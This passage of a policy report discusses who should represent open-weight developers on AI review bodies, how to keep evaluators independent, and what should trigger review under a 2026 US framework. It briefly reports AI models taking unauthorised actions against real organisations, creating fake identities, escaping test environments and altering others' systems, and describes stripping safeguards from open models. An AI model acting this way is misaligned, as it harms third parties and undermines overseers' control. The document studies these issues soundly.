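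Makers of derivative models range from the start-ups in the Little Tech Association to hobbyists. They would want the review of a base model to cover ordinary adaptations, because most of them would have to stop if every altered copy needed a new review. Some deliberately remove a model's tendency to refuse requests, so a board may be least willing to seat the people who know most about defeating safeguards.

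Chinese laboratories are the hardest group to represent. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* calls them the global default for open weights. They know more than anyone else about how the strongest open models were made and what is coming next. They would presumably want access to the American market without handing unreleased weights to reviewers close to the US government. But according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), one person familiar with the White House talks said that a voluntary process works on companies that want the government's goodwill, and that "China doesn't care about that". An American open-source representative would therefore often be discussing models whose makers had no part in choosing that person.

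The Manhattan Institute's proposal shows how far these interests diverge. It would give the leading laboratories antitrust protection to cooperate on security. In return, they would publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once those models had passed independent risk evaluations. Start-ups that adapt models would get a steady supply of American ones. OpenAI and Google would lose some freedom to decide what to publish, and Reflection AI would have to compete with free models from much richer companies. Any of these companies could hold an open-source seat, and they could reasonably vote differently.

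### The White House preview of August 2026

Open developers can be left out of consultations when nobody has settled who speaks for them, as happened with the US government's review framework. In June President Trump ordered officials to write a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models before release. They finished it by the 1 August deadline and went over it with selected companies on 4 August, but did not publish it. Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, reported that a month later only a few people had seen it, and that officials had generally left smaller and open-source companies out of their conversations.

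*'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) cites sources who said that "a variety of smaller companies" attended the August meeting alongside Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Open models came up in the discussions, according to people familiar with them quoted in Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Reuters' *White House briefs AI firms on plans for model review* (2026) reports that Reflection AI had also attended a briefing in May on the planned order. The participants named in these reports include large publishers of weights and one smaller firm, but no non-profit laboratory, foundation or host such as Hugging Face.

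Officials could fairly have said that open developers didn't need to be there because the framework covers only closed models. The exemption may even help open developers, since they face fewer hurdles while they catch up. But on the same day, officials told industry members that they were considering extending the framework to open weights, according to Mitchell (2026) in *SCOOP*. Open developers could end up under terms that others had discussed without them.

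An exemption can also reduce sales. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported a fear that customers would turn to closed models they saw as "government-approved". Companies working with open weights told her they didn't know whether they could submit a model. In Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*, industry sources similarly warned that firms outside the briefing might not opt in because they knew too little about the process.

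On 9 September, 28 organisations asked Trump to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the group, which included the conservative Americans for Prosperity and the consumer advocates of Public Citizen. They argued that sharing the framework only with the largest companies disadvantaged smaller and open-source laboratories and could lead to regulatory capture. A company that knows the rules can prepare for a review while it builds the model, whereas a competitor that hasn't seen them has to guess and may have to redo the work.

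The 28 signatories included no well-known open-weight developer and no open-source software foundation. They were mostly advocacy groups, and Americans for Responsible Innovation has pushed for more enforceable federal rules, which many open developers might not welcome. The signatories shared open-source developers' interest in seeing the document, but nobody in open-source development had chosen them as representatives.

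The strongest defence of secrecy is that published criteria would show adversaries what reviewers check and what they miss. The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* accused the coalition of ignoring this argument. That was a little unfair, because the signatories had accepted that the government might need to withhold some portions for national security. The White House has argued that parts of the evaluation should stay secret. A spokesperson added that officials wouldn't "broadcast" material just because it was unclassified, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*.

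The Next Web answers that the government can publish the parameters of a review without the contents of its tests. An attacker learns little from knowing who conducts a review and how long it takes. The same is surely true of the rules on who may submit a model and what happens to the weights afterwards. Exact thresholds are harder to publish safely, because a developer who knows the score that triggers a review could aim just below it. But officials could describe the kinds of capability they look for and tell each developer privately whether its model is covered. This answer seems to justify publishing most but not all of a framework.

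The government has not yet accepted the distinction. Allen's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) explained that the non-profit Protect Democracy sued on 1 September to get the framework and related records. On 30 October the government withheld all 30 records it had found, including the seven-page framework, and claimed that it could not reasonably separate out any part for release. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) found no court ruling on those grounds in the documents it reviewed. If the claim is right, the seven pages contain almost nothing but sensitive detail, but outsiders cannot check this.

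### Being heard without a seat

A public comment round is the easiest way to include people who have no seat on the review body. After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked a group of experts for a report on frontier AI policy, and in 2025 they published a draft and invited comments. The AI Alliance, which IBM and Meta founded, was among the groups that sent comments.

The AI Alliance complained in its *Feedback on the Draft Report by Joint California Policy Working Group* that the draft treated open source only as a question of transparency and neglected its other benefits. It also objected to making model developers "micromanage" what others do with their models. The same summarising tool might handle a restaurant menu or a patient's symptoms, so the Alliance wanted each company in the chain to deal with the risks it understands best. This is a real contribution from people who publish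 models, and closed developers would have had less reason to make it.

But the experts had set the questions. The Alliance answered five, including what it found valuable in the draft and where scientists struggle to agree, and none was specifically about open weights. The Alliance offered no method for testing a model after users have removed the safeguards. Three of its five examples of open models or projects came from IBM, alone or with NASA. A submission like this is easier for a company, whose policy staff can write it during working hours, than for a volunteer, who has to write it in their free time.

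Even so, California's open developers were better placed than those who missed the White House meeting, because they could read the draft. A comment round also requires no security clearance or nondisclosure agreement, and it works well for general rules on thresholds and test methods. It can't work for a decision about one unreleased model, because the evidence is confidential and the reviewer may have only a few weeks. Open developers need a representative who takes part in those decisions, and someone has to choose that representative.

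### Ways to fill a seat

Government appointment is quick, and officials can check a candidate's finances and background before the work starts. SB 1047 would have filled its open-source seat this way. But officials tend to choose people they already know, and in Washington those people mostly work for large companies. Officials may also forget open-source developers altogether. When Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" in October to coordinate federal AI policy, the groups it was to work with included consumers, religious organisations and AI companies, but not open-source developers as a separate group, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

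Foundations could nominate candidates instead. They know who has done serious work and who can deal with people they disagree with. But large technology companies help fund some foundations, including the Linux Foundation. A person can also be an expert on licences without knowing much about training a model, and most developers of open models have never authorised a foundation to speak for them. Asking several foundations for names, and requiring each to publish its main donors, would reduce the problem but not remove it.

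Elected representatives answer to the people they represent, but only if someone can define who those people are. Each definition favours a different group. One vote per company would help start-ups and leave out hobbyists. Votes in proportion to downloads would favour the largest publishers, including Chinese ones. One vote per account on a code-sharing site would invite fraud, and AI makes this worse. During British government tests in July, models from Anthropic and OpenAI took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Nolan reported that these included creating fake identities on GitHub, the main site for sharing code.

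A smaller electorate is easier to protect. Debian, a volunteer project that makes a version of the Linux operating system, lets only its accepted developers vote for its leader. A review body could similarly limit the vote to people with a record of work on published models or widely used tools. But whoever kept the list of eligible voters would have a good deal of influence over the result.

Rotation avoids having to decide which group matters most, but it is slow. If seven groups shared one seat in two-year terms, each would wait 12 years between terms, which is too long in a field that changes within months. The first group would also have more lasting influence than later ones because it would be on the board when the original rules were written.

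Choosing by lot is hard to manipulate, since campaigning can't affect a random draw. But the draw may pick someone who lacks the skill or the time, and it doesn't guarantee a mixture of backgrounds. Suppose 60 of 100 qualified candidates work for large companies and the body draws two of them. The chance that both work for large companies is 60/100 × 59/99, or about 36%. Drawing one person from each of two pools removes that risk, but brings back the argument over who belongs in which pool.

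The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has a nominating committee pick its leaders. It draws the committee's ten voting members by lot from volunteers with a record of taking part, with no more than two from the same employer. An AI review body could copy this fairly closely. A random committee of known contributors would be difficult for one company to control, and it could still reject candidates who were unsuited to the work. If the committee had two seats to fill, it could reserve one for people who publish base models and the other for people who host, adapt or maintain them.

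### What can stop a good candidate from serving

Even a fairly chosen representative may be unable to do the job, and the first difficulty for volunteers is time. If a body reviewed six models a year and each took ten working days, an unpaid member would give up 60 days, or about a quarter of a working year. Few people can do that unless an employer pays them, so an unpaid seat would tend to go to someone from a large company whatever the selection rule. The body should pay members a fixed fee from its general funds, and no single donor should be able to withdraw it.

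Confidentiality terms also limit whom a representative can consult. Open-source developers usually argue in public, where anyone can correct a mistake, but a representative who has seen an unreleased model's test results can't discuss them in a public forum. If the rules of the review are secret too, the representative can hardly consult anyone. Publishing those rules would help, since the representative could ask other developers whether a testing method made sense without revealing which model it was for. A small group of advisers under the same confidentiality terms could discuss what has to stay private.

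Some material may also be classified. Trump's June order classified the government's benchmarking of cyber capabilities, and the national-security tests in Hassabis's plan might be classified too. Security clearances generally go only to US citizens, and the checks can take months. Requiring clearances also gives the government an indirect veto, since it can refuse to clear a representative it dislikes. A body could reduce these problems by keeping a cleared substitute ready and giving uncleared members a written summary of the classified findings.

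Nationality can be an obstacle even when nothing is classified. The June order against Anthropic barred it from sharing the two models with foreign nationals, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google to join White House AI safety meeting*. Under a similar order, a French engineer from Mistral could sit on the board but could not access the model under review. Restricting the seat to Americans would avoid this problem but exclude many of the people who build and maintain open models. It would be better for the body to decide in advance which results a foreign member may see, and to ask the government for an exemption where it needs one.

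The representative's employer may be the hardest problem. OpenAI publishes some weights and signed the July letter, so a loose eligibility rule would let one of its employees hold an open-source seat. That person might sincerely believe in open models and still have a closed laboratory's conflict of interest. A stricter rule could require that the weights of the employer's most capable model be public. OpenAI and Google would then compete for the closed developers' seats, while Ai2 could still qualify for an open-source one. Mistral would become ineligible whenever its best model was closed, which is a real drawback. Hosts would need a further condition. A host that belongs to a developer or a chip maker shares its owner's interests, so the body should treat the two as one company.

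## Recruiting technical experts and keeping them independent

Technical experts, like open-source representatives, can have conflicts of interest through their employers, and the problem is more widespread among the experts. Most people who can test frontier models work for the companies that build them, or depend on those companies for contracts or access. A review body still has to recruit from this group, so it needs rules that make the experts' findings believable to competitors and the public.

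### The expertise a review needs

Specialists in model evaluation design the tests and interpret the scores. Agents have made this work harder. Sayash Kapoor, who studies agent evaluations, told the Associated Press that earlier methods checked only the final answer, such as whether an agent had booked the correct flight. An evaluator has to look at every step to find a serious mistake the agent made along the way.

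Cybersecurity specialists judge whether an attack from a test would work against a defended network, and biologists judge whether a model's answers would help someone in a laboratory. Few people know both fields. In a Future of Life Institute survey (2025), OpenAI listed four organisations that had tested one of its releases. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) covered cyber, chemical and biological capabilities as well as autonomy. METR also measured autonomy, Pattern Labs tested hacking skills, and Apollo Research looked for deception.

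The body also needs people who can keep weights secret. The Council on Foreign Relations paper predicts that a body with pre-release access to every frontier laboratory would become one of the world's most valuable targets for espionage. Secrecy matters even when a developer plans to publish a model's weights, because the reviewers may advise against release, and theft of their copy could then have much the same effect as publication.

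To review open weights, the body needs testers who have modified models themselves and know which safeguards are easy to remove. Many of these people are hobbyists or start-up employees who make derivative models, and a board would hesitate to seat some of them. The body can more easily hire them as testers, because testers report results and have no vote on the release.

Board members need to know enough to question a test result, but they don't have to be able to run the test. In the illustrative board of 15, four of the eight expert seats could go to specialists in evaluation, cybersecurity, biology and altering open models, and the other four to people with other backgrounds, such as law or public health. Permanent staff should be able to design tests, alter models and protect weights, because every review of an open model uses those skills. Outside evaluators make more sense for skills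 the body needs less often, such as a virologist's for two weeks a year. A body that contracted out all its testing would struggle to recognise poor work, so its own staff should be able to repeat at least part of each outside test.

The body has to recruit experts before a model arrives, because outside evaluators have had very little time for testing. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the Substack writer miclchen collects examples from companies' and evaluators' own reports. METR had two weeks to evaluate OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and did most of its work on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in one week. The biosecurity group SecureBio tested two versions of GPT-5.5 in eight days.

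AI can do some of the work when there are too few people. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI investigating, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, and they admitted that the agents' judgment was significantly worse than that of human researchers. Most of the strongest agents come from companies under review, so a body that relied on them would depend on those companies in another way.

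### Who pays the testers

A Council on Foreign Relations publication compares AI companies funding their own evaluators to bond sellers paying for credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. A company or bank that wanted to sell bonds paid an agency to rate how likely investors were to get their money back. The seller could switch to a more generous agency, so a strict agency risked losing customers. The agencies gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that later collapsed, and according to the publication, this payment model undermined public trust.

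The comparison with credit-rating agencies fits some designs better than others. If one body reviews every frontier model and all developers pay into a common fund, no developer can look for a more lenient reviewer, though it can still threaten to leave while review is voluntary. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI might only certify auditors, whom the laboratories would then choose and pay, which would be much closer to the credit-rating system. Each company also hires its own auditor under the White House Accord.

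Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture at least $1 billion over five years to place evaluators inside Anthropic, according to *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* (Constantin, 2026). That is about $200 million a year, or 20 times the budget of the US government's testing centre. Accenture has the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so it is both a customer and a supplier of the company it evaluates. Anthropic wrote that the money should come from pooled or government sources, and that it was paying directly because neither existed yet.

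A pooled fund needs a rule for how much each developer pays. A flat fee per review would hardly matter to Google, but it could stop a non-profit laboratory like Ai2 from publishing a model. Charging in proportion to revenue would be fairer to developers that give their models away. But the largest closed laboratories would then provide most of the budget, and if one that paid 30% of it left in anger, the body might have to dismiss nearly a third of its staff. Developers could reduce this risk by committing several years of funding in advance.

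The Council on Foreign Relations proposal would split safety specifications, shared testing tools and evaluations into three functions with separate finances. It would ban industry money for the specifications, but suggests that companies pay for the tools through an engineering body such as MLCommons, which develops benchmarks. Governments and charities could plausibly pay for the specifications, since writing them probably costs much less than running large tests. Open-source developers might still distrust a charity that had campaigned against open weights, so the body would have to publish its donors even if none came from industry.

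### Disclosure, recusal and cooling-off periods

Disclosure is the easiest remedy. Each expert would list their employers, shares, grants and consulting work from recent years, and the body would publish the list. They should repeat this every year, because a public member can acquire new interests after joining. The "composition drift" described in the Council on Foreign Relations piece starts with that kind of change.

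Disclosure does not change an expert's incentives. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had paid some private consultants and that the payment did not depend on what they found. That term rules out the most direct kind of bias, but a consultant who wants another contract could still be reluctant to write a damaging report.

Recusal means an expert stays out of a decision in which they have an interest. Beth Barnes, one of the possible scientific advisers to the planned Standards Authority, heads METR. If she took the post and the Authority certified auditors, she would have to stay out of decisions about METR and probably its competitors.

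Recusals can also block a decision or shift the balance of votes. Suppose the illustrative board is deciding on one model and neither group of developers votes, which leaves eight experts and two officials. If a decision still takes ten votes, a single recusal makes it impossible. If it takes two-thirds of those voting, a decision needs seven votes when all ten take part and five when three experts step aside. But those three recusals also raise the officials' share of the votes from a fifth to more than a quarter. The body could restore the balance by calling in substitutes, if it could find some without ties to the same laboratory.

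A cooling-off period makes people wait before they move between a company and a body that judges it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, recommend one for moves in both directions. A wait before joining the body keeps people from reviewing a model they recently helped to build. Reviewers who must wait before joining a company are also less likely to treat their job as a way to get a better-paid one.

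Models change so quickly that a specialist who had to spend two years away from a frontier laboratory before joining the body may have lost much of the knowledge that made them worth hiring. Few specialists would accept a job that temporarily barred them from most employers in their field afterwards, unless the body paid them while they waited. If the body had 20 specialists who stayed four years on average, five would leave each year, and paying each of them for a year after they left would raise the specialists' wage bill by a quarter.

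A former employer is also a poor guide to someone's opinions. Miranda Bogen led responsible-AI strategy at Meta before becoming the founding director of the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy and Technology, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). She now criticises the industry's proposals for outside testing. A permanent ban on former employees would exclude people like her, who know how a company handles unwelcome findings. A one-year ban seems a reasonable compromise for general work, with a longer or permanent ban on reviewing a model the person helped to build.

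Shares need a separate rule, since former employees may hold them long after the waiting period ends. Shares in a private company can be hard to sell quickly, so the body could set a deadline for selling them and keep the expert out of related decisions until they are sold. The rule should also cover shares in open-weight companies and chip makers, or the body would be ignoring conflicts of interest on one side.

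### Pay, secondment and the US testing centre

A government can employ testers who don't depend on fees from the industry. It usually can't match the industry's pay, so it may use secondment, in which another employer lends it staff for a fixed period. A secondee from a frontier laboratory brings current knowledge, but expects to return and may take secret test questions back. Secondees from universities and national laboratories are a safer choice, though they may have less experience with the largest models.

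Public funding also exposes testers to political pressure, a worry about the Commerce Department's testing centre (CAISSI, until recently CAISI). The Associated Press reported that the centre hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months. The head of the centre's parent institute has been acting director since then, and other staff have left.

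The centre's $10 million a year would pay for only 20 specialists if each cost $500,000 with overheads, leaving nothing for computing. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. A company under review may have mixed motives for asking, but public money that Congress controls is still a better source of funding than a contract with the company.

In August members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its safety reports. The account of its informal reporting to the White House doesn't show that anyone changed a finding, though that is harder to check without published reports. A fixed term for the director, a legal duty to publish non-sensitive results and a multi-year budget would offer some protection, and none would require industry money.

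Government testers can also lack the access they need. In April AISI could not verify the safeguards in the final configuration of GPT-5.5, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI said its own testing campaigns had confirmed that the safeguards blocked the serious attacks that testers had verified. AISI had the skill to check this claim and no financial reason to favour OpenAI, but it could not test the final version properly without OpenAI's cooperation.

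### OpenAI's outside reviewers

The outside reviews that OpenAI arranged in November 2026 raise the same issue of access. On 12 September its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", with desks, badges, laptops and the right to publish. Constantin reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026) that ten days later the company set out seven principles for assessors, including time for it to fix problems before publication. OpenAI had not yet named any assessors or agreed terms with them.

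OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. It set out protocols for disclosing conflicts of interest, observing cooling-off periods and resolving disputes. OpenAI said the assessment programme also supported its commitments under the White House Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

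*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms under which staff from Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, will spend six weeks examining how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. They will see at least one internal model and the models' unedited reasoning, though Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers computing, equipment and workspace. OpenAI must approve the staff, can refuse requests for more access, and can ask for redactions of non-public information. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

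The terms also give Transluce editorial control of its report and let it say publicly which requests OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full text and can hear complaints. In June, by contrast, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR (2026) published about its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison is rough because the two evaluators had different tasks, but Transluce's terms seem clearly better.

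Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work inside OpenAI for four months and study whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Under the agreement with OpenAI, Apollo may explain publicly what limited its work. The newsletter writer thezvi quotes more of the agreement in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo can publish something it learned from an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI can't ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable.

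METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful actions. OpenAI acknowledged that this was narrower than what METR proposed. Goodfire studies the inner workings of models, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. thezvi thought this looked much like contract work. The work may well improve the models, but a review body couldn't treat it as an independent check.

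Critics compared these arrangements with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). She said conversations with staff matter because they show outsiders what they have missed. Mother Jones, whose parent company has sued OpenAI, objected that a company under investigation was choosing which staff investigators could interview. According to thezvi, none of the four projects checks the most basic point, whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

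Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also saw the programme as a retreat. thezvi reports that the stated reason for dismissing them involved information they had shared during an outside safety collaboration. He argues that the dismissals, fair or not, could discourage other employees from speaking to assessors.

OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. The company went further than any law required, and some restrictions, such as checks on who enters its offices, are ordinary security. But Altman had described the access specifically, and Transluce's account confirms that the access isn't what he promised.

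Financial rules alone wouldn't have dealt with this. Transluce could disclose that it takes no money from OpenAI, and OpenAI could still decide what Transluce sees. A review body therefore needs access rights that the developer can't vary from one reviewer to the next. Reviewers of open weights depend less on the developer after publication, because anyone with enough computing power can then repeat the tests without the developer's permission. Repeating the tests can expose a biased or careless review, though too late to take the model back. Before publication, reviewers still depend on the developer to provide the files.

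### Registers of auditors, and someone to check them

Governor Newsom approved a California law on independent verification organisations, which evaluate AI, on 9 September 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January and sets up a voluntary framework under the state's Government Operations Agency, according to Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. Verifiers will have to show suitable expertise, use credible methods and stay independent of the companies they assess. Working groups will take advice on safety standards, so open-source developers could ask them for tests that suit published weights.

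A companion law concerns the registration of AI auditors, judging by its title in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The March 2026 version banned conflicts of interest and the unauthorised disclosure of information, according to a machine-written summary in AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*. An earlier version also let members of the public report misconduct. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) estimated that running that version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. The upper figure equals the whole budget of the federal testing centre, which suggests that policing auditors properly could be expensive.

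A review body could recruit from such a register and ask the state about candidates' past misconduct, but it would still have to test their skills, and there is little agreement on how to do that. According to the Council on Foreign Relations publication, there is "no settled science of frontier assessment," and evaluators often don't report how uncertain their results are. Two honest auditors could therefore reach different findings on the same model, and an outsider might wrongly blame bias.

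Brundage and colleagues offer the most detailed plan for dealing with this. They define four levels of assurance so that readers can tell how far to trust an audit. The first is roughly the best of current practice. The second gives auditors more private information, reduces their reliance on the company's claims, and covers the whole company. The top two aren't yet feasible, and the highest would let auditors rule out significant deception by the company. The plan would also standardise the terms of engagement so that companies couldn't shop for a lenient auditor.

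The proposal would place a non-profit "auditor of auditors" above the auditors, modelled on the American board that oversees the accountants of public companies. The government would approve the non-profit's standards, and the non-profit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. This would help most where laboratories hire their own auditors, because an auditor who wrote a weak report to please a client could lose the right to work. The proposal's co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could gain work if audits became common. These staff have practical experience of the problem, but a body that adopted the plan should also consult people who don't sell or run evaluations.

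In a September paper that Bogen co-wrote, the Center for Democracy and Technology also warned of capture and of "regulatory moats", which are rules that protect established companies from new competitors. According to Broadband Breakfast, the Center noted that most industry proposals focus on catastrophic risk and could miss harms to civil rights. Audit requirements could easily become a moat against small open-weight developers if only a few expensive firms qualified to do the audits. Bogen has also argued that outside testers can't change what companies do without other tools, so a body would need some power to act on what its experts find.

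Accreditation should cover open weights explicitly. An auditor can be good at reviewing a company's monitoring and internal controls without ever altering a model, and those controls stop applying once the weights are public. The body could ask each applicant to remove the safeguards from an existing open-weight model and measure what the model can then do. Many people outside the large laboratories could attempt this, including university researchers and makers of derivative models, so the body would have more candidates who don't depend on a company under review.

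## Deciding which open-weight models must be reviewed

Even a well-staffed body could test only a few of the published models, so it needs a rule for choosing which ones. Existing laws and proposals use benchmark scores, training compute, developer revenue or release method. Each of these criteria can miss a dangerous open-weight model or include a harmless one.

### What can trigger a review

Test scores come closest to measuring what a reviewer cares about, and both Hassabis and the US government chose them. But a score depends on how the tester runs the test. A published model that refuses hacking tasks will do badly on a hacking benchmark and stay under the threshold, even if a user could quickly train the refusals away and get a much higher score. If the threshold is relative, such as "state of the art", an open model that qualified for review last month may no longer qualify after a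 new closed model raises the record, although the open model is as dangerous as before. Scores can also select the wrong model, such as a weak one whose training data included the test questions.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is commonly estimated as six times the number of weights times the number of pieces of text in the training data. Meta's Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from 2024, had 405 billion weights and trained on about 15.6 trillion pieces of text, which gives roughly 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. That is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and below the 10²⁶ that American laws use. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model from the same year, had 671 billion weights but used only 37 billion of them for each piece of text. It trained on 14.8 trillion pieces, so the estimate is about 3.3 × 10²⁴. That is below both thresholds, although DeepSeek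 reported that the model matched or beat Llama on most tests.

De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, says a compute threshold is appealing because developers can measure compute, know the amount before training starts, and can't avoid buying expensive hardware. She also notes that developers can plan a training run to stay just under the threshold, that better algorithms get more from the same compute, and that further training that uses little compute can add abilities without crossing it. With open weights, someone other than the developer may do that further training. Reviewers also have to rely on the developer's compute figure, because nobody can determine it from the weight files. And a fixed threshold will cover more ordinary models as chips get cheaper.

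A revenue threshold can spare small developers, but it may also exempt a model that earns nothing because its developer gives it away. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill from July, would require companies to be able to shut down their models. In *AI #179 Part 2*, thezvi points out that the bill's coverage depends on a model's past revenue, so every new model starts out uncovered, and he considers the first day the most dangerous. Revenue rules usually also count the revenue of a developer's affiliates. This stops a rich company from avoiding the rules by putting its laboratory in a separate firm, but a small open-source laboratory could acquire new duties just because a large company bought it.

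A rule can exempt open-weight models from review or treat the publication of weights as a reason for review. An exemption lets a developer avoid review by publishing, and it leaves unclear how to treat a model that the developer sells as a service now and publishes later. If publication alone triggered review, the body would have to look at thousands of small models that add nothing to what people can already do.

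De Mooy would treat any single number as an administrative screen and combine it with tests of dangerous capabilities, checks for later changes and attention to how the developer releases the model. That seems right. A body could use compute and a cheap public benchmark to find candidates, then decide based on what a model can do once its refusals are removed. Open release should affect how the body tests a highly capable model, but not whether it does. De Mooy notes that for decades American export controls used published limits on things like encryption key length as a screen, alongside secret tests.

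### Executive Order 14409 and the framework

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave officials 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring the hacking skills of AI models and to design a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency, after consulting other officials, decides which models are skilled enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is still building is covered. It can also give the government access for up to 30 days and help choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early.

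The 30 days come before release to those partners, though news reports often shortened this to 30 days before release. A developer that publishes a model's weights to everyone at once has no partner stage, so it is unclear how the 30 days would apply. A rejected draft from May would have allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

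The order doesn't mention open weights. It measures only hacking ability, so it wouldn't cover a published model that was dangerous in biology but poor at hacking. It also states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of new models, and posting weights online is plainly publication. A later administration would need another legal basis to make review compulsory.

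Officials have confirmed very little about the framework. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that a White House official confirmed the document was final and that a meeting with industry would follow, but gave no details of its contents. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said on the record at a conference in Las Vegas that open-source AI had a "tremendous role" and that the framework should be "flexible". He warned that a regulatory regime would be obsolete within 48 hours. None of his reported remarks mention an exemption.

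Everything known about the exemption comes from unnamed sources. In POLITICO's *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) cited three people who said the policy would not apply to open-source or open-weight models. Ramkumar (2026) wrote in the Wall Street Journal's *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that only makers of closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking capabilities were expected to submit them. His sources added that companies and officials could interpret "state of the art" differently, and that Meta and SpaceX might not have to take part. According to a Bloomberg report published in The Straits Times as *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, officials told the top American companies on 4 August that Chinese open-weight models would not face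 government tests either.

The three reports are consistent, but they describe the same meeting and may share sources. NDTV Profit's *China's Open-Weight Models Will Be Spared US Safety Tests* reports that the White House had no immediate comment. The exemption is probably real, but its terms are unknown because the framework has not been published. It may also be temporary, since officials were reportedly considering extending the framework to open weights.

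### The argument over the exemption

The administration has not explained the exemption, so the reasons given for it come from commentators and the industry. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests that a safety review, especially a voluntary one, is "pretty toothless" because anyone can remove the safeguards from downloaded weights. It also suggests that the exemption might encourage American companies to publish more open weights and compete with China. Small developers would add that a review takes time and staff they don't have.

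The point about safeguards is correct if the review looks only at safeguards. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, replies that people can get round the protections of closed models too, by fine-tuning them or training another model on their answers. This reply is fairly weak, because fine-tuning a closed model normally happens on the developer's servers, where the developer can watch for it and stop it, and the copycat model is often less capable than the original. A better answer is that a reviewer can measure what the model can do without its safeguards. That measurement stays valid after users remove the safeguards, and the government would need it to warn hospitals or banks before publication.

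MacCarthy's examples are stronger. During a cybersecurity test, a mistake by the outside firm running it let Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 onto the internet, and the model altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no sense in excusing it from testing just because people will be able to download it. According to researchers he cites, Moonshot's Kimi K3 also escaped its test environment, though it did not break into anyone else's systems. He also reports that Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI asked a Chinese open-weight model without guardrails how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and the model answered. This shows that the model's refusals were gone, but not that the answer was accurate or better than what a library could provide.

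Some data support the competition argument. In August, 60% of American requests through OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) takes this figure from a congressional report, which also found that American models can cost up to 30 times as much for the same amount of text. OpenRouter's data doesn't include use on private servers, so the true share could be higher.

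A month of testing before launch seems unlikely to have much effect on which models companies choose. Airbnb, DoorDash and the coding company Anysphere told the report's investigators that they choose models for performance, cost, speed and flexibility, and a review affects none of these directly. The delay would hurt American developers most if Chinese rivals skipped the review and launched first. An American developer that publishes a new model every few months could lose a noticeable part of each model's useful life. A shorter fixed deadline for the review would solve most of that problem.

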